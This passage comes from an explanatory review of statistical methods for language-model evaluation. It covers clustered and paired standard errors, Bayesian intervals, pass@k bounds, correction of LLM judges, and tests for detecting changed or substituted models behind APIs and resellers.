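Questions often come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller then assumes only that the groups, or clusters, are independent. If $s_i$ is the score on question $i$ and $\bar s$ the average score, the clustered standard error is

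$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i - \bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum adds the deviations within a cluster $c$. If they tend to have the same sign, their sum is large and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.9 times the ordinary one.

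To compare two models on the same questions, Miller recommends computing the difference in score on each question and then the standard error of those differences. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels. If the models' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.5 and there is no noise between runs, pairing halves the variance. Miller's example gives a reduction of a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the correct reduction is a half, from $2/12$ to $2/12 - 2/24 = 1/12$.

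The same framework gives the number of questions a comparison needs. In this example, detecting a true difference of 3 percentage points 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate, requires about 730 questions. Miller's figure of 969 uses a variance of 1/9.

Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that noise between runs usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions that remained after pairing. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that an unpaired comparison with one run per question can detect is about 11 points. Either pairing or averaging many runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

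This is compatible with the small benefit of repetition that Zhou and colleagues found, because they measured it for single scores. If two models have the 50% accuracy and variance split of the LeetCode example, and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9, pairing removes 90% of the variance from difficulty but none of the noise between runs. Unlimited repetition would then halve the standard error of the difference but narrow each model's own interval by only 14%.

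For the fixed-benchmark target, pairing does not change the standard error, because the difficulty of the questions is not random and so adds no variance for pairing to remove.

### Small benchmarks and Bayesian intervals

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies, when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model answers all 20 questions of a small test correctly, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 100%. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 84% to 100%.

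Bowyer and colleagues drew true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 datasets for each. With 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time. The shortfall is larger for very accurate models. At a true accuracy of 95%, the normal interval from 100 questions contains the true value only about 88% of the time.

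They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes the plausible accuracies before the test, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior and $S$ correct answers out of $m$, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+m-S$. The middle 95% of that distribution is a credible interval. Given the prior and the model of the data, the accuracy lies in it with probability 95%.

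In the simulations, the Bayesian intervals had close to the nominal coverage at every sample size, including for clustered questions and paired models, where the standard alternatives failed on small samples. This comparison favours the Bayesian intervals because the simulated accuracies were drawn from the prior, which guarantees correct average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues also tried priors that did not match the simulated accuracies, and the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than those based on the normal approximation.

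Bowyer and colleagues' disagreement with Miller is small in practice. Miller assumes a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions. At 100 questions, an interval with 92.5% coverage is about 9% too narrow, whereas a pooled interval used for the wrong target is off by a factor of two.

A Bayesian interval can describe performance on the given questions or on questions like them. Bowyer and colleagues estimate an accuracy that would apply to new questions. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (*Don't Pass@k*, 2025) estimate the average success probability on the given questions, using a separate uniform prior for each question. Their estimate ranks models in the same order as average accuracy because it transforms every model's score by the same formula, $(n\bar s + 1)/(n+2)$.

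Uniform priors are a strong assumption for a hundred questions, even though they look harmless for one. Suppose a model always solves 90 of 100 questions and never solves the other ten. After five runs, the estimate is $(4.5 + 1)/7$, or 79%, and the 95% credible interval runs from about 76% to 81%, although the true score on these questions is 90%. The priors imply that success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a question solved in all five runs still gets an estimate of only 6/7. The rankings are unaffected, but such an interval can't be read as a range for the score itself.

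### The two accuracies in NIST AI 800-3

In NIST AI 800-3, a February 2026 report, Keller and colleagues call the fixed-benchmark target "benchmark accuracy" and the population target "generalized accuracy". They evaluated 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages).

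They compared three ways of computing intervals. The simplest divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. On GPQA-Diamond, its intervals were valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. A "regression-free" method, which uses several runs per question, gave narrower intervals for both targets. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

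A generalized linear mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. In its simplest form, it is the Rasch model that PromptEval uses, with language models in place of prompt templates. The mixed model also assumes that question difficulties are normally distributed, which lets it generalize to new questions.

The extra precision depends on these assumptions. Keller and colleagues found that the mixed model estimated uncertainty more efficiently when it was well specified. A normal distribution may poorly describe a benchmark on which a model solves most questions either every time or never. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out a similar trade-off for clusters. A simple mixed model uses one variance for all clusters, even if some passages have highly redundant questions and others do not, while Miller's formula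 takes the correlations directly from the data.

The mixed model also separates the sources of uncertainty. A group of models scored about 83% on average on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, results varied less between runs of the same question than on the fallacy task, but more from question to question. More questions would therefore be particularly useful for the table task, and more runs for the fallacy task.

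### Success in at least one of many attempts

Programming and mathematics benchmarks often report pass@$k$, which is Access@$k$ with $k$ runs of the same prompt in place of $k$ wordings. If $c$ of $n$ runs of a question succeeded and $k$ is no larger than $n$, an unbiased estimate for that question is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The estimate of pass@$k$ is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain at least one success. With 3 successes in 10 runs, 24 of the 45 possible pairs contain a success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.53.

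The formula does not work when $k$ is larger than $n$, and researchers are often interested in that case because they want to know which problems a model could ever solve. Suppose a model fails a problem in all 128 runs. This result barely distinguishes a success probability of zero from one of 0.5%. A model with a 0.5% success probability would fail 128 times in a row about half of the time, yet it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts.

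The solved problems still give a lower bound on average pass@1024. A single success proves that a problem's success probability is above zero, and several successes make success in 1,024 attempts nearly certain. An unsolved problem could contribute anything from zero to almost one. Ye therefore concludes that when $k$ is far above $n$, the data support only a lower bound on the average. A narrower range requires an assumption about how success probabilities are distributed.

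Ye compared two small models on 1,060 mathematics problems with 128 runs each. One had learned from the outputs of a larger model, and the other was a version of it with further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The 95% intervals for the fixed set of problems were:

| Target | Original model | After reinforcement learning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of problems solved at least half of the time | 57–65% | 67–72% | +1.5 to +15.6 points |
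| pass@1024 | 88.5–100% | 86.5–99.6% | −13.5 to +11.2 points |

After the additional training, the model reliably solved more problems. It is still unclear, even with more than 135,000 answers from each model, whether the training changed the range of problems the model can solve at all.

The plug-in bootstrap, a common shortcut, would have hidden this uncertainty. It treats the observed success rate $c/n$ as the true probability and resamples the problems to get an interval. For pass@1024, it gave the original model an interval from 87% to 91%. Ye tested the method in simulations with known success probabilities. The target was a score that counts a problem fully if its success probability reaches a cut-off of 1%, 2% or 5%, and partly if it is lower. In 41 of 135 settings, the intervals' coverage was clearly below the nominal 95%.

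The main reason is bias. With a cut-off of 1% and 32 runs, a problem with a success probability of exactly 1% should count fully, but 72% of the time it will show no successes and the plug-in estimate will count it as zero. Resampling the problems cannot reveal this error, just as resampling images cannot reveal the bias of FID. Each setting was simulated only 15 to 30 times, which is enough to show that the method can fail badly but not to measure its coverage precisely.

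Ye's own method considers every possible distribution of success probabilities and keeps those compatible with the observed counts. The key step is to compute the expected noise for a fixed set of problems. This noise is small when most probabilities are near 0 or 1. The resulting interval covers the fixed-benchmark target at least 95% of the time for any number of problems and runs. The method is very cautious, and in a separate check its underlying condition failed in at most 0.2% of simulated datasets, when 5% would have been acceptable.

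### When a language model does the grading

So far, the score on each answer has been taken as correct. Language models now grade many open-ended answers, and a judge that is too lenient inflates the score by the same amount however many answers it grades. Prediction-powered inference corrects this with a small sample of human labels. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, describe a version for a fixed set of $N$ answers. The judge gives every answer a score $\hat y_i$, and people label $r$ answers, chosen at random, with $y_i$. The estimate is

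$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{\text{labelled}} y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} \hat y_i - \frac{1}{r}\sum_{\text{labelled}} \hat y_i\right).$$

The number $\lambda$ controls how much weight the judge receives. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is just the average human label.

Suppose a judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 500, it approves 82% and people approve 74%. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 74% + (80% − 82%) = 72%. The judge's approval rate in the sample is 8 points higher than people's, so the correction subtracts 8 points from its rate on the full set.

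With the best choice of $\lambda$, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(1-\frac{r}{N}\right)S^2\,(1-\rho^2),$$

where $S^2$ is the variance of the human labels and $\rho$ is their correlation with the judge's scores. In the example, the human labels alone would give an interval of about ±3.8 points. A judge with a correlation of 0.8 reduces this to ±2.3, but one with a correlation of 0.5 only to ±3.3. A poor judge therefore does not invalidate the interval, but it saves little human work.

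Emmenegger and colleagues also use labels from related tasks to recalibrate the judge. They prove that, in large samples, rescaling or shifting its scores brings no further gain because this leaves the correlation unchanged, so only a nonlinear adjustment can help.

The correction depends on how people choose the answers to label. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) simulated samples in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to be included as others. Prediction-powered inference did not remove the resulting bias, because the judge's errors in such a sample differ from its errors overall. Unequal selection is acceptable if the analyst knows the probabilities. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) favour items whose labels are hard to predict and weight each prediction error to offset the item's chance of selection.

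The interval of ±2.3 points also applies only to the average human label for these 10,000 answers, not to new runs or new questions. Wu and colleagues distinguish between the error from labelling only part of a set and the error that arises because the set is itself a sample. If the 10,000 answers came from 100 questions with a between-question variance of 0.1, the interval for new questions would be about ±6.6 points, and labelling more answers would hardly narrow it.

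### Are benchmark questions a sample of anything?

The population target assumes random sampling, but benchmark authors rarely draw questions at random from a defined list. Miller describes the super-population as hypothetical. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent LeetCode problems rather than a random selection, and they call the population reading of their results an idealisation. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026), a study of comparisons between AI agents, states that its benchmark results cannot support claims about future submissions without a sampling frame or a good argument for exchangeability. A strict critic could conclude that only the fixed-benchmark interval has a clear meaning.

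Wang replies that people rarely care about the fixed set itself. There are exceptions where solving those particular problems is the goal, such as a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems. Otherwise, ignoring the choice of questions leads to odd conclusions. Suppose two models always give the same answers to 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. The second model is certainly better on the fixed set. But the number of correct answers would typically vary by about five from one such set to another, so a lead of two is no evidence of greater ability.

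Wang's argument explains why people want the population target, but it does not show that the questions are a random sample. The best defense of the population view is to treat it as a model of what would happen if the same authors wrote more questions in the same way. We can then use its interval to test whether luck in the choice of questions could explain a result. But the score may vary less than the formula implies if the authors fix the number of questions per subject, or more if they write many questions from one source.

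If a model's training data included the benchmark's questions, the model's score will be too high, and neither interval accounts for this error. Authors can check for it by writing a second set of questions with the same procedure. For a model that scored 84% on 500 independent questions, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4.5 points between the two sets. A much larger drop would suggest that the model was trained on the old questions or that the new ones were harder.

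## Observation of deployed systems: is the same model still being served

A model's score on the same 500 questions can also fall because the provider has changed the model. Most users reach a model through an API, which accepts prompts and returns text but does not show what produced it. The provider may store the weights at lower precision to save money (quantization), train the model further, change the system prompt, or make a mistake. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe how infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. After such a change, earlier estimates no longer describe the distribution of outputs that users get, and outsiders can look for the change only in those outputs.

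### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a two-sample problem. The auditor chooses a distribution $\pi$ over a set of prompts, then draws $N$ pairs of prompt and answer from a trusted reference $P$ and $N$ from the API, $Q$. The null hypothesis is

$$\pi(x)\,P(y \mid x) = \pi(x)\,Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

The reference may be published weights that the auditor runs, or the same API at an earlier date. The hypothesis covers only the prompts in $\pi$, under fixed decoding settings and up to a maximum length, so it would still hold if the provider changed the model's behaviour only on other prompts.

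The test statistic is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, the kernel-based distance used earlier for images. A kernel that equals 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise could detect any difference given enough data, but long answers almost never repeat word for word, so a small sample gives it nothing to count. Gao and colleagues instead use a string kernel related to the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token:

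$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}.$$

With this kernel, the distance at a prompt is, up to a constant, $\sum_i \sum_v \big(P_i(v) - Q_i(v)\big)^2$, where $P_i(v)$ and $Q_i(v)$ are the two models' probabilities of token $v$ at position $i$. The test therefore compares token frequencies one position at a time. This works with few samples, but it ignores how tokens combine. Suppose one model answers "Edinburgh Scotland" half of the time and "Cardiff Wales" the other half, while another answers "Edinburgh Wales" and "Cardiff Scotland" equally often. If each word is one token, the distance between the models is zero.

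In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 snippets of Wikipedia as prompts, an average of ten answers per prompt, and a 5% significance level. The test's median power to detect quantized and watermarked versions of five open models was 77.4%. It detected light retraining more than half the time, even when the retraining used computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It had little power to distinguish 32-bit from 16-bit arithmetic.

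They then audited 31 endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) that served four Llama models. Providers legitimately use either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, so the null hypothesis allowed both, and a test rejected it only if the endpoint differed from both the 32-bit and 16-bit references. This keeps the false alarm rate from exceeding the chosen level, because an endpoint that serves one of the two precisions has at most that chance of testing as different from the matching reference. They repeated each test on ten samples and flagged an endpoint if at least half of the tests rejected. A change that a single test catches 30% of the time would therefore usually go unflagged.

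The audit flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, and each set of prompts cost less than $1. The results describe services in the summer of 2024. One of the nine providers withdrew its endpoints that August, and the results are no guide to what the others serve now.

### Prompts at which two tokens are nearly tied

Repeating hundreds of long answers every hour is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues reduced the cost by choosing prompts for which even a tiny change in the model shows up in the first token. Suppose two tokens lead and their scores differ by $g$. At temperature $T$ the leading token has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-g/T})$, and the information that one sample gives about a small change $\delta$ in the gap is

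$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}{T^2}.$$

If the tokens are exactly tied, $p(1-p)$ stays at 1/4 and the information grows without limit as $T$ approaches zero. For example, a 0.05 change in the gap between tied tokens moves the leading probability from 50% to 51% at temperature 1, but to 99% at temperature 0.01. If the tokens are not tied, $p(1-p)$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-g/T}$, where $g$ is the gap between them. This is faster than $1/T^2$ grows, so the information falls to zero.

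Exact ties should almost never occur. In real services, limited numerical precision and the run-to-run noise described earlier make near-ties behave like ties, so the method depends on effects that other methods try to remove. To find prompts with near-ties, the program sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It found at least one such prompt for 78% of 131 endpoints.

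The simplest test then flags a change when a token appears in the old sample or the new one but not in both. With three new samples, two tied tokens would give the same answer all three times with probability 1/4, so a quarter of checks on an unchanged model would raise an alarm. In the live study, Chauvin and colleagues instead measured how far the token frequencies had moved, averaged over up to five prompts, and required the shift to last at least four days.

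Over 23 days of monitoring, 53 endpoints showed eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The other changes probably lasted too long to be sampling noise, but their causes are mostly unknown. A move to different chips could also break a tie between equally likely tokens without any change to the weights.

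### False alarms in repeated testing

A monitor that runs every day has many chances to raise a false alarm. Thirty independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false alarm 79% of the time, and hourly tests would give about 438 a year. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, examined the common practice of comparing a recent window of scores with a baseline and repeating the test after every new observation. This practice raised a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. On streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

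An e-process controls the error over the whole period of monitoring. It behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler's expected wealth never rises, and a theorem by Jean Ville implies that the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. An analyst can therefore check the wealth after every observation and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm however long the monitoring lasts.

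Suppose a model is supposed to answer "Edinburgh" 90% of the time, and an analyst wants to detect a fall to 80%. Each "Edinburgh" multiplies the wealth by 0.8/0.9, and each other answer multiplies it by 0.2/0.1. Under the null hypothesis, the average multiplier is $0.9 \times 0.889 + 0.1 \times 2 = 1$. If the share has fallen to 80%, the wealth reaches 20 after a little over 70 calls on average. Lowering the chance of a false alarm to 0.1% raises the threshold to 1,000 and the average delay to about 160 calls. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) places this trade-off in the older field of change-point detection, where the analyst sets the alarm threshold to limit false alarms while keeping the delay short.

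In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) use such methods to monitor live services. Every few hours, their system sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts, turns the answers into embeddings, and compares them with a baseline by a permutation test. It combines the p-values over time and, after an alarm, starts again with a new baseline. In trials with deliberate changes, the next check detected a different model family, a new version, different serving software and quantization. The system needed 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

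One weakness is that every p-value uses the same baseline. If the baseline is unrepresentative, all later p-values will tend to be low, so a method that multiplied them as if they were independent would raise too many alarms. Leshin and colleagues report no false alarm rate that would show how much this matters.

If a language model judges the outputs, a falling score may also mean that the judge has changed. To detect this, Li has the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled answers. The product under test cannot affect those scores, so a shift in them must come from the judge. When Li replaced the judge with another version, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs.

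### Tests of resellers

Resellers, also called relays, pass requests on to other companies' models and can save money by substituting a cheaper model. Testing a reseller means checking whether its answers match those of the official service today.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, check whether a reseller is serving the official model by comparing answers to questions about obscure facts. They look for questions that the official model answers the same way every time but that other models tend to answer differently. The official model's answers can be wrong, because the test measures agreement with them and not accuracy. They ask the official model each question again, count how often it disagrees with its own earlier answers, and calculate a 99% Clopper-Pearson upper limit for that rate. The audit flags a reseller whose disagreement rate is significantly above the limit.

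In controlled tests, the method caught all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense for a reseller and raised no false alarm in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With only 16 comparisons, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. A later round had no false alarms in 28 comparisons. Treating all 44 comparisons as independent trials lowers the upper limit to about 7%.

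Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask models to pick a letter, number or colour from a list. Models have different favourites, so the frequencies of their choices serve as a fingerprint. The test compares 50 answers to each of five prompts with 1,000 stored reference answers per prompt, and combines the five p-values through

$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \tan\big[\pi(0.5 - p_j)\big].$$

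Combining one p-value of 0.001 with four of 0.5 gives about 0.005, so one informative prompt is enough. By the same formula, a p-value of 0.999 would cancel the 0.001.

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) estimates the KL divergence between a provider's answers and those of the official service. It sends each of 12 fixed prompts to the provider repeatedly, sorts the one-token answers into categories, and compares their frequencies with probabilities reported by the official service. The estimate would be positive on average even for a perfect copy, so the method simulates this bias and subtracts it. All six third-party hosts of a DeepSeek model differed significantly from the official service, which showed no significant difference when tested the same way. The calculation treats the reference probabilities as exact and repeated requests as independent, so its p-values may be too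 small.

The five audits from 2026 compare as follows:

| Audit | Live endpoints | Cost | Results with a known answer | Found in live services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauvin and colleagues | 53, for 23 days | $0.52 per endpoint per year, if hourly | AUROC of 0.90 for small changes to nine open models | 8 lasting changes |
| Leshin and colleagues | Several hosts of Kimi K2 | 800 short requests per check | All five kinds of change detected | One host changed at nearly every check, another never |
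| Fang and colleagues | 28 on six platforms | Up to $0.67 per audit | 155 of 155 substitutions, 0 of 16 false alarms | 7 flagged |
| Wu and colleagues | 7 | 600 one-token requests per host | Official control not flagged | 6 of 6 third-party hosts flagged |
| Miao and colleagues | None; 16 trusted reference models | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | Over 99.5% correct decisions for the four models costed | Not tested |

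Fang and colleagues flagged seven endpoints, six of which claimed to serve Claude models. Two of the seven were close to the decision threshold, and others were far beyond it. On one platform, answers sold as Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with the reference 48% of the time, while the official model disagreed with itself 4% of the time.

### What a detected difference means

With enough samples, a test will distinguish two services that run the same weights on different chips, just as a goodness-of-fit test with enough data rejects every fitted model. An auditor therefore has to decide which differences to allow, and that decision can reverse the test's result.

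Fang and colleagues ran Model Equality Testing on genuine models under various system prompts and temperatures, and counted 29 false alarms in 30 trials. A new system prompt or temperature changes the output distribution, so the test was right to reject its null hypothesis. The alarms were false only in the sense that no one had substituted another model. Their own method raised no false alarms in the same trials, because most changes of style don't affect agreement on facts. The test by Miao and colleagues is also sensitive to settings. It rejected every time they kept GPT-6 Sol in place but gave it a persona or told it to prefer certain options.

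Finding the cause of a change usually requires other evidence. When Leshin and colleagues saw a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Fang and colleagues likewise say that their flags do not establish why an endpoint differs.

A difference between versions also doesn't have to be a loss of quality. In the 2024 audit, the distance between two versions of a model explained only 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy on programming problems differed ($R^2 = 0.392$). Some pairs were far apart because they failed in different ways. Wu and colleagues found almost no relation between their measure of divergence and accuracy on difficult science questions. In their agent tests, the host with the most extreme deviations in long texts passed 83% of the quarter of tasks with the least model output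 and 14% of the quarter with the most. This is weak evidence that the deviations caused the failures, because longer tasks are probably harder on any host and the gap to a comparison service did not grow steadily with length. An auditor who cares about quality should measure it directly, although this costs more.

All these tests also need something to compare with. An auditor can run the published weights of an open model, but for a closed model the only reference is the company's own API, which the auditor has to trust. If the company updates its model, a stored fingerprint goes out of date, and an honest reseller may appear to be serving the wrong model. Without a reference, an auditor can still compare a service with its past, as Chauvin and colleagues do, but this cannot show whether the service was serving the right model at the start.

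A dishonest reseller can defeat any test based on outputs if it recognises the test prompts and sends only those to the genuine model. Fresh prompts that resemble ordinary requests are harder to recognise. A reseller can also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. In simulations by Fang and colleagues, two rounds of testing detected this 95% of the time once the substituted share reached 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models.

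### Replaying the computation

A verifier with more access can run a much stricter check. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that many servers draw a token by adding a random number, generated from a seed, to each token's score and taking the largest total. A verifier who has the weights, the decoding settings and the seed can therefore work out which token the server should have chosen. In the paper's experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched.

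When the provider's token differs from the verifier's, the verifier calculates how far the provider's token fell short. If the verifier's best total is 5.31 and the provider's token has 5.30, rounding could explain the mismatch, but a shortfall of 3 is much harder to explain that way. The average shortfall over 300 tokens separated 4-bit quantization from honest runs with an AUROC above 0.999. Detecting subtler losses of precision took thousands of tokens. A second version detects 4-bit quantization from only two tokens and needs no shared seed, but the provider must send compressed records of the network's internal values, and these records do not show that it sampled the text properly.

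The shared seed also prevents a provider from hiding quantization by adjusting the temperature. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted a quantized model's temperature until its text had the same average log-probability under the reference model as genuine text. A test based on that average then did little better than guessing, while the seeded test still worked.

The verifier still has to decide how much noise is harmless. For one model, an honest run with different software deviated about as much as a run with reduced precision, and the researchers left the honest run out of their main set of acceptable runs. They regard which runs to accept as the user's choice. Cryptographic proofs would avoid that choice, but one system they cite takes about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

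Anyone can spot-check an open model at temperature zero, because no seed is needed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B on about 500,000 tokens each. Groq and SiliconFlow behaved much as their advertised precision implied. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their deviation. A dishonest host could pass this check by serving the right model only at temperature zero. To verify ordinary traffic, the host must accept or disclose seeds. The checker also needs the model's weights, so only the company that holds them can check a closed model.
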